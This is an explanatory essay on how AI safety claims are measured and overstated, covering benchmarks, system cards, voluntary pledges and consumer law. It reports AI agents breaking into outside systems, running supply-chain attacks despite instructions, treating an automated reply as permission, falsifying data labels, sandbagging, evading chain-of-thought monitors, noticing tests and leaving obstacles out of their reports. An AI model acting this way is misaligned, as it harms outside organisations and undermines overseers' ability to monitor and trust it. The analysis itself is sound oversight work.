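The negative figure may exaggerate how much dishonesty grows with scale. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues score honesty as the share of cases in which a model does not lie, including those where it evades the question or has no consistent belief. A weak model that knows little has fewer beliefs to contradict, so it can score well without being especially honest. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect differences in knowledge. Lying rates for well-known models still ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2, and the researchers attribute such differences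 largely to design decisions and later training.

### The verdict on alignment theory

Ren and colleagues also draw the much broader conclusion that "alignment theory" is counterproductive as a guide to safety research and that measurement should replace it. By "alignment theory" they mean choosing research problems by reasoning, mostly through argument, from large risks down to specific questions about machine learning.

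People can argue that both AdvGLUE and jailbreak tests measure unusual failures that general ability will not fix. This was true of the jailbreak tests but not of AdvGLUE, and researchers could not have known that from the argument alone. This is a good reason to measure a benchmark's correlation with general capability before claiming that it isolates safety.

The data do not test the broader conclusion, though. The study's two alignment benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measure which answers people prefer in conversation. Many theorists worry instead that a highly capable system could pursue the wrong goal in a situation unlike its training, which neither benchmark tests. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if such failures persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks do not capture them. This gap is a reason to build better benchmarks, but it does not show that the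 theorists are wrong.

Ren and colleagues' criticism of scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, has a similar problem. They call GPQA a scalable oversight benchmark and show that more capable models score higher on it. But the GPQA paper offers its difficult questions as material for experiments, for instance on whether experts can get reliable answers from a more knowledgeable model. A model's own score does not measure how well such supervision works. Ren and colleagues have a stronger case against researchers who train a model to answer more of these questions correctly and describe that as progress in oversight.

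Researchers could test whether alignment theorists make poor predictions by asking them in advance which benchmarks will track capability and counting how often they are right. Instead, Hendrycks wrote lists of "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against most fields, and the study printed them beside the measured correlations. One argument was that truthfulness and honesty are different because a model can know the truth and say something else. MASK relies on this distinction, so a conceptual argument helped researchers decide what to measure.

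The body of the paper is more moderate than its conclusion. In the body, Ren and colleagues write that speculation about AI risks can help identify possible failures, and that they object mainly to using long chains of abstract reasoning to make claims about how neural networks behave. Their results support this narrower position much better than they support the conclusion.

### Making better benchmarks

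Benchmarks can fail in ways other than tracking capability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports conclusions about what the test is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences to see how well their creators had established construct validity.

Most of the papers (78.2 percent) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example from alignment research. If two research groups disagree about what harmlessness is, a model can improve on one group's test and get worse on the other's. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

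Just 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without these, small improvements are hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and its successor refuses 93. If each model faced its own random sample of requests, the difference could easily be due to chance, yet a company could truthfully announce that the refusal rate had risen.

These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, and only 8.1 percent of the papers were about alignment, so they do not show that safety benchmarks are worse than others. Bean and colleagues also left out tests that companies publish without peer review, which may be better or worse. Reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately well. Even so, the review gives readers a reason to check how a benchmark works before accepting its score as evidence of safety.

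Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety benchmarks report each benchmark's capabilities correlation and try to design it so that greater ability alone does not improve the score. They doubt that rules about how to use a benchmark are enough. For example, early researchers studying whether image models could cope with blurred or damaged pictures proposed metrics that adjusted for general ability, but later researchers gradually returned to metrics that did not. Building the adjustment into the score, as root mean square calibration error does, is safer.

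Bean and colleagues suggest another way to separate the skills a safety test measures. If the test also requires world knowledge, researchers can test that knowledge first and adjust the score for it. They can do the same for reading long instructions or producing answers in a particular format. They should also study a model's mistakes to see whether it failed because of the property they care about or for an unrelated reason.

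Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on advanced chips to check benchmarks against dozens of models, and they have published the results for every model and question. A researcher with a new safety benchmark can now run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings with relatively little computing.

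## Safety claims at model launches and the evidence behind them

Most people hear about a model's safety when a company launches it. The company publishes a short announcement, which customers and reporters read, and a system card that few people finish. These documents contain four kinds of safety claims, and the company should give readers different evidence for each.

| Kind of claim | Typical wording | What the company has to show |
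|---|---|---|
| Comparative | "Our best-aligned model" | Results for both models on the same test, under the same conditions, and a test that doesn't favour the new one |
| Threshold | "Does not reach the dangerous level" | Where the threshold lies, what result would have crossed it, and a serious attempt to bring out the model's full ability |
| Process | "Tested by outside experts" | Who tested the model, for how long and with what access, what they found, and what the company did about it |
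| Residual risk | "The risk is low" | What could go wrong, how likely it is, how often the safeguards would fail, and how certain the company is |

A company can bias a comparison through its choice of test, even unintentionally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than earlier models did. But the prompts came from attacker programs that OpenAI had instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected those models to do worse for that reason. Suppose an old and a new model each give dangerous answers to 10 of 100 prompts, and only one prompt defeats both. If testers keep just the 10 prompts that defeated the old model, it will fail all 10 and the new one will fail once. The new model will look ten times safer, although the two failed equally often on the original 100.

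Which results a company chooses to advertise also matters. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model achieved the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behavioral audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated the same day, reports that when the model worked as an agent without its usual safeguards, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model tested. Both results can be true, but the summary mentions only the audit.

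The announcement also says that METR and another outside group, Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before release. Readers need more detail than this to judge such testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the card, OpenAI printed Apollo's conclusion that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the testing period was short and the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

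Claims about residual risk are the hardest to support because they depend on both the model's behaviour and the strength of its safeguards. If a model has a 1 in 100 chance of attempting serious sabotage, and the company's monitoring would miss one attempt in 10, the chance of undetected sabotage is 1 in 1,000. If the next model is half as likely to attempt sabotage but monitoring would miss half of all attempts, the chance rises to 1 in 400. The company could truthfully call the new model better aligned even though the risk had more than doubled.

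### Do the test results support the conclusions?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on his website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman criticised the threshold claims of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He wrote that their models' results often looked strong, especially for biological and cyber threats, and that the companies usually did not explain why those results still indicated safety. He also thought the companies were failing to draw out their models' full abilities and publishing too little for outsiders to tell how much they had missed.

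One of Stein-Perlman's examples is OpenAI's o3. OpenAI said its models were close to the point where they could give novices real help in making known biological threats, which was its threshold for high risk. It published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, meaning that it could hardly register further improvement. On the others, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI did not say how it had concluded that o3 was still below the threshold, or what result would have changed its mind. He thought the scores suggested that o3 had dangerous capabilities, and certainly didn't rule them out.

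OpenAI may still have been right about o3. A model can outscore experts on written questions but be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, who has to handle materials and notice when something has gone wrong. But OpenAI needed to make that argument, and ideally to test it by comparing novices with and without the model. Stein-Perlman was criticising a missing step in OpenAI's reasoning, which would be missing even if the conclusion were true.

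*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, is milder. It says that published results give the public evidence for safety claims and let outsiders examine the methods, but it asks developers to be more transparent where reporting is still limited. Several companies also partly answered the criticism in 2025. Because their tests could not rule out biological misuse, they added safeguards, and so they no longer had to prove that their models were harmless.

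Some later threshold claims come with clearer reasons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not as able to replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The company says it reached the second judgment because Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Because Anthropic published this reason, critics can dispute whether those weaknesses would stop an attacker.

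Tests may still fail to show a model's full ability. *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz's review of that model's card, discusses failures that include the model idling for eight hours during a 24-hour study that cost $10,000. Mowshowitz argues that no smart user would have let this happen, and that the model should be judged by what such a user can get out of it. An attacker would presumably step in too.

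### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, about six weeks after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, made the narrower claim that Astra was "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", one of the models involved in the breach.

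One prominent piece of evidence came from simulated workplaces, where the models used email, web browsers, and sales and project software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but each task could be completed safely. The rate of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaks of private data, fell from 18.8 percent with Sol to 3.4 percent with Astra.

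Those figures, which Tom's Hardware repeated, describe the models without the confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells an agent when to stop and ask for the user's approval. Users get the policy by default, and with it the improvement is smaller:

| Misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the confirmation policy** | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
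| **With the policy (users' default)** | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |

Both comparisons are fair if the company labels them. The figures without the policy better reflect the model's own behavior, and those with it are closer to what customers get. The improvement also looks like real differential safety progress. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, and general ability alone does not seem to explain the results. In the previous generation, Sol did worse than Terra on this test, although Sol scored higher on OpenAI's main health benchmark.

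A second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model and had an automated monitor flag misconduct. Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra 34. But the monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting or answering, and OpenAI disclosed at the same launch that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information there. If both models misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80 cases with Sol and 40 with Astra, Astra would receive half as many flags despite behaving no better. There is no evidence that the effect was that large. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions would usually stand out even without the reasoning, though subtler misconduct might not.

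OpenAI calls this a loss of monitorability, and it was the worst news in the card. Astra could do more without writing out any reasoning, and it had more control over the reasoning it did write. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had asked the model to evade oversight. Transformer quoted Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, as saying he was "deeply worried" by the trend because this kind of monitoring had no good substitute.

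Astra also remarked more often that it might be in a test, in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. To check whether this could explain the results, OpenAI left out every task in which either model had said this, and Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags. The check is useful, but it can't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

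The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less favourable result. It simulated difficult hacking tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and tested whether Astra would attack software projects that were not part of the test. OpenAI's card reports that Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The card gives no corresponding figures for Sol, but AISI included the comparison in its own account, published on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, Sol in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

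On this test, the model that OpenAI called better aligned behaved worse than its predecessor. Several things limit how far this result generalises. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks in the public product, and Astra may have acted differently because it suspected a simulation. Completing an attack also takes skill, so a more capable model would score worse even if it were no more willing to attack. However, AISI found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned activity generally. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

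### What the headline was entitled to say

On launch day, OpenAI had good evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol on most of its alignment tests. An accurate headline would have added that Astra recognised tests more often and that its reasoning was harder to monitor. Calling Astra "the world's most aligned model" went well beyond the evidence. The alignment tests in the card compare Astra with OpenAI's own models, so they cannot establish how it ranks against Anthropic's or Google's models. The larger problem is that alignment includes what a model does when it believes nobody is checking, and OpenAI's own findings showed that this had become harder to determine.

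Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, doubted even the good results. In one test, OpenAI planted a forbidden target near a very hard hacking problem. Sol attacked the target in 55.4 percent of attempts and Astra never did. Greenblatt said he was not encouraged when specific bad behaviours fell from a high rate to almost zero, because this suggested that OpenAI was covering up particular problems without fixing the drives behind them. In a revision of the card six days after launch, OpenAI said it had not built training exercises to target this test or reproduce the breach, and had created several other tests after Astra's training ended. That is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that it trained for the test, but AISI's result, from a test that OpenAI did not design, gives Greenblatt's worry some support.

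The headline safety claim was therefore overstated. OpenAI can't claim it was unaware of the contrary evidence, since most of it, including the first AISI figures, was in its own card. But it would be unfair to say that OpenAI hid the evidence, because Transformer's criticism relied heavily on what the company had disclosed. People who saw only the launch video or a news alert, however, lacked the information in the card that they needed to correct the headline.

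OpenAI emphasized alignment less at its next major release. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, opens with quality and price. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's statement that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. He credits OpenAI with stating some of the bad news plainly, but argues that similar scores mean losing ground because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

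### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's system cards give an overall rating of the risk that a misaligned model will cause a catastrophe. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, Anthropic based this rating partly on a comparison with Fable 5, a model whose risk it had already rated as very low. Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Mowshowitz quotes the resulting rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

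Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the risk as "low rather than very low". It referred readers to the company's August risk report and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in such tests. The rating for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, remained "low".

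The rating therefore rose because Anthropic had become less sure of its earlier reasoning, not because Opus 5.5 had done worse than Opus 5. A weakness of rating models by comparison is that a mistake about one model carries over to every model the company compares with it. To judge whether the July rating was an honest error, an outsider would also need to know when Anthropic learned of the three intrusions, since it disclosed them only days after publishing the Opus 5 card.

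Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment rating on eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Setting out the argument this way lets critics dispute specific steps, as an article from Redwood Research does. It argues that companies overstate the reliability of alignment assessments, because models probably recognise the tests, may not be showing their full abilities and could be underperforming on purpose. The article also says that METR seems to broadly agree with the companies that the assessments are reliable, though with more uncertainty.

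Anthropic's change of its risk rating from "very low" to "low" is modest evidence against safety-washing. A company that cared only about appearances would have preferred to keep "very low", and readers learn more from a rating once they have seen it get worse. However, the incidents were already public, so the old rating would have been awkward to defend, and "low" still sounds reassuring. Without a number or a definition, readers cannot tell how much the risk rose or what Anthropic must now do differently.

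OpenAI's disclosure about monitorability is stronger evidence of candour, because outsiders would have struggled to discover the problem. Even Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought and had to compare Astra with an older model. The disclosure also gave OpenAI's critics their best material. OpenAI still released Astra and cited the model's good alignment results as the reason for its confidence, although those results are harder to trust when a model recognises tests and reveals less of its reasoning. A company that reports bad news in the card can still exaggerate in the headline.

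### When the evidence arrives late

A system card is most useful on launch day, when customers decide whether to adopt a model and reporters write about it. If the card comes weeks later, or never, readers can't use it to check the company's announcement when the announcement has the most influence. A card published on time can cause a smaller version of this problem if important parts are added later.

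OpenAI published Astra's card with the model but revised it several times that month. On 9 September it added a warning that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. That day it also rewrote the section on how Astra reasons about being graded and removed a chart, saying it did so to reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. It also added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later another on "dots", its always-on agents powered by Astra.

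A dated list of changes is good practice, and a company that openly corrects its mistakes should not look worse than one that does not. But the warning of 9 September did not depend on any new experiment, so OpenAI could have given it at launch, next to the zeros it qualified.

### Claims that leave out internal use

Most launch claims concern the product that customers will use, with its filters and monitoring switched on. Companies often run the same models internally under different conditions. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that tests it ran after the Hugging Face breach indicated that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. Those safeguards were off when the breach happened, so the claim, which may well be true, could reasonably reassure customers but not Hugging Face.

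Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, an article for Fortune, reported similar concerns from Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI. At a briefing on 29 September, Chan said that models inside the companies may not have been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but didn't name one. Judging by those incidents, he said, the evaluations that companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model themselves. Chan has connections in the industry, having just co-written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

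Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran tests without its public safeguards. It said its models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into the three organisations. Measuring a model's full hacking ability may require removing such safeguards, but preventing harm then depends on how well the test environment is isolated. AISI, a government institute, has also published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its own cyber tests, and on 1 October it described changes to its security.

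The companies now take some steps that Chan's remarks do not cover. In Astra's card, OpenAI says it has added encryption and stricter access controls, and that it monitors all internal use of Astra with tools and alerts people who can stop a task. It also says that the model must pass alignment tests before wider internal use, and that it paused work that did not meet the new rules. Earlier launches could have included similarly specific claims about internal practice. However, outsiders have little way to check these claims, and in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training again.

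Anthropic's risk report covers internal use at length and claims that such use is more likely than outside customers' use to lead to a misalignment catastrophe. If that is right, a launch claim that covers only the public product leaves out the larger part of this risk.

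## Public safety promises and whether they bind

Outsiders can compare a launch claim with test results because the model already exists. When a company makes a promise about the future, they have nothing to test yet, so they can only read the wording and ask how much it would restrict the company once keeping the promise becomes expensive.

Five features largely decide this:

1. A specific trigger. "If our models become dangerous" leaves the company to decide when the promise applies, while a named test and a passing score do not.
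2. A stated action, such as stopping training or withholding a model from sale. "Taking appropriate steps" could mean almost anything.
3. A check by someone other than the company, with access to the evidence.
4. A cost for breaking the promise, such as a fine, a lost contract or the departure of staff who relied on it.
5. Limits on rewriting. If a company can amend a promise the day before it applies, it never has to break it.

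The first two features let outsiders tell what keeping the promise would involve, and the other three give the company a reason to keep it. A company may sincerely intend to keep a promise that has none of these features, and a weak promise isn't safety-washing if the company presents it as weak. It becomes safety-washing when the company lets people mistake a statement of intent for a firm commitment.

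### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models, sharing information about risks and protecting their model weights, the parameters a thief could copy to run a model without its safeguards.

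The promises applied only under narrow conditions. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, so it placed no obligations on a company that stayed behind the leaders. The September text covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version included a penalty, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, so it could score zero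 for work it had done without publishing evidence of it.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking and tracing AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
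| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives the software company Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Weight security comes last either way. Companies have a fair reason to disclose little about it, since a detailed description of their security could help thieves. That reason doesn't apply to rewards, which attract nobody unless the company advertises them. The top score overstates how well companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and mostly got the points anyway. The other half averaged 84 percent.

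All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues point out that the market already rewards companies for reporting capabilities. Other promises were too vague to score with much confidence. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

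Some companies claimed to have kept promises, but the researchers could not confirm it. Salesforce, for example, cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems.

The study cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because a company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 would score the same as one that started because of its promise. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments suited its business practices better.

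### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a much stronger promise in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describes this as a commitment to pause.

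The pledge had a trigger and an action, but Anthropic could change it, and revised the policy several times. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the testing interval from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that rushing made the tests worse, and that the threats in question did not warrant protection against such insiders. Both arguments are reasonable, but in each case the company relaxed a requirement around the time it became hard to meet.

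Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) said that the policy's danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. The company's models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act by the time models became this capable, but the political climate had turned against regulation. It added that one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards, and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

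Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

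The company could have foreseen much of this in 2023, when it already had competitors. Governments' failure to act is a better reason for changing course, because it was new information.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it "cannot commit" to alone. Anthropic still promises to delay dangerous models if it has a significant lead, but only for as long as the lead lasts, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise applies if several companies are level and one of them is careless, which may be when a delay matters most. A later version adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but does not commit it to doing so.

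Some of the replacement promises are easier to check. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and commission a yearly outside review. That review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. Its board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic must publish each change by the day it takes effect, so critics may get no warning. In April 2026 it strengthened outside review by letting the trust request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

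Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and said it rests on trust because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. According to Mowshowitz, some observers concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

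*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the policy change, concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy that way more than a dozen times, and had told the commenter outright to hold the company to it. This is one person's account, but the post's concession makes it more believable.

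Events in November 2026 were an early test of the new policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

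Anthropic's pause was therefore close to what its dropped pledge had required. That counts in its favour, since a company that had dropped the pledge only to avoid delays would have had little reason to pause. But the old pledge covered training as well as release, and because the pause was voluntary, Anthropic could also choose to end it.

### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page long and voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

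- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed

These actions are more specific than most of the promises made in 2023. A journalist can ask each company to name its auditor and the members of its committee. However, the terms set no deadline and no danger threshold at which a company must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies also lack a common auditor or testing method. The auditors report to the company's own board, and the terms don't require anyone to publish the findings, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether an audit found serious failings.

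The accord has no penalty either. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The companies will meet to write the standards. Conrad Stosz had criticised something similar when he said they wanted to set their own auditing terms.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law could add the penalty that the accord lacks and require publication. The day after the signing, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the commitments should give people more confidence in the companies' technology. That was premature, because nobody could have completed an audit under the accord by then.

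### Can a broken promise still do good?

One argument for ambitious promises is that they can help even when a company falls short. Employees can quote them, journalists can compare them with what the company does, and courts can sometimes hold the company to them. If critics punished every shortfall as hypocrisy, companies might promise only what they already do. By this reasoning, a company that builds seven of ten promised safeguards is better than one that promises only three and builds them all.

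Anthropic's safety policy is the best support for the argument that public safety promises can change what companies do. Anthropic says it developed more accurate filters against chemical and biological weapons to meet its own standard, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. The company is assessing its own policy, but the other companies' frameworks are public and the filters are in use.

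Anthropic has also met some goals that it calls non-binding. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, published by Anthropic, records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic both set the goal and graded the result, so the grade deserves some caution, but critics can still examine the specific date and standard of comparison.

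The 2023 commitments support the argument less well. Wang and colleagues had to turn phrases such as "protecting children" into their own criteria before they could judge companies against them. Employees and journalists can press a company much more easily when it has promised a specific resource, as OpenAI did when it pledged computing power to its Superalignment team. They can use the accord in the same way by asking for the auditors' names, but it is too new to tell whether such pressure works.

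The argument also overlooks people who act on a promise before the company abandons it. An engineer may take a job because the employer has promised to pause, or a legislator may decide that a law can wait. Criticizing the company later does not undo the engineer's time there or the delay in passing the law. Employees also lose much of their leverage once the company withdraws the promise. Critics can still quote the old version of Anthropic's policy, which remains on its website, but they did not get the pledge restored. The argument therefore works badly when a company presents its goals as commitments, though it works well when the company openly calls them goals.

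### Telling a revision from an empty promise

The most useful evidence of whether a company meant its promise is what it did before changing it. A developer that seriously expected to pause would have estimated the cost, decided who could order the pause and warned its investors. Records of such planning would be strong evidence of good faith, and messages in which executives said they would never comply would be strong evidence against it. Outsiders rarely see either, but they can see whether the company spent money on keeping the promise while it was in force. Anthropic did so when it built the ASL-3 safeguards. It also admitted to missing a test deadline by three days, which suggests that it was tracking its compliance.

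The timing is harder to interpret. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It then removed the pledge to pause. A company would behave this way if it were trying to escape a burdensome promise, but also if it discovered, as the threshold got closer, that the promise was unworkable.

Anthropic's later conduct could help distinguish between these explanations. The company blamed the lack of coordination between developers. If it meant this, it would again accept a firm duty to pause once its rivals adopted strong safeguards that outsiders could verify. Refusing for a new reason would suggest that the original explanation was an excuse.

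It also matters what a company does when people believe its promise is stronger than it is. The public evidence suggests that Anthropic meant its pledge and later decided that the drawbacks of keeping it when other companies did not were too great. But employees made an overstated safety claim when they told people the policy bound the company, because Anthropic had always been able to rewrite it. Whether this was safety-washing depends on whether the company's leaders knew what employees were saying and chose not to correct them.

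## When a misleading safety claim is unlawful

A company can break US consumer law by making a misleading safety claim, even if it sincerely believed the claim. Legal deception is therefore easier to prove than safety-washing, which also requires that the company knew the claim was misleading or was careless about whether it was. But consumer law mostly covers what companies tell people who might buy or use a product, so it doesn't apply to many statements about AI safety.

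### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and many states use similar tests, with three steps:

1. The company represented something, or left something out. A picture or a product demonstration can be a representation as much as a sentence can.
2. This was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Nobody has to find a customer who was actually fooled, and a literally true statement can fail if the overall impression is false. When a company addresses a particular group, such as parents, what matters is how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
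3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or how they used it.

The wording of the legal test varies by state. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI uses the test from a 2003 state case, which requires that the practice be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer "to the consumer's detriment".

The developer in the earlier example had a model that refused 99 of 100 dangerous requests, but only 60 once testers reworded them. If it advertised only the first figure to schools, a head teacher could reasonably conclude that pupils would struggle to get dangerous answers, and might buy the model for that reason. The advertisement would probably be deceptive even if the marketing staff did not know about the second test.

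A company's knowledge matters more when a court sets the penalty. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. This distinction is similar to the one between safety-washing and an honest error.

### Substantiation and vague praise

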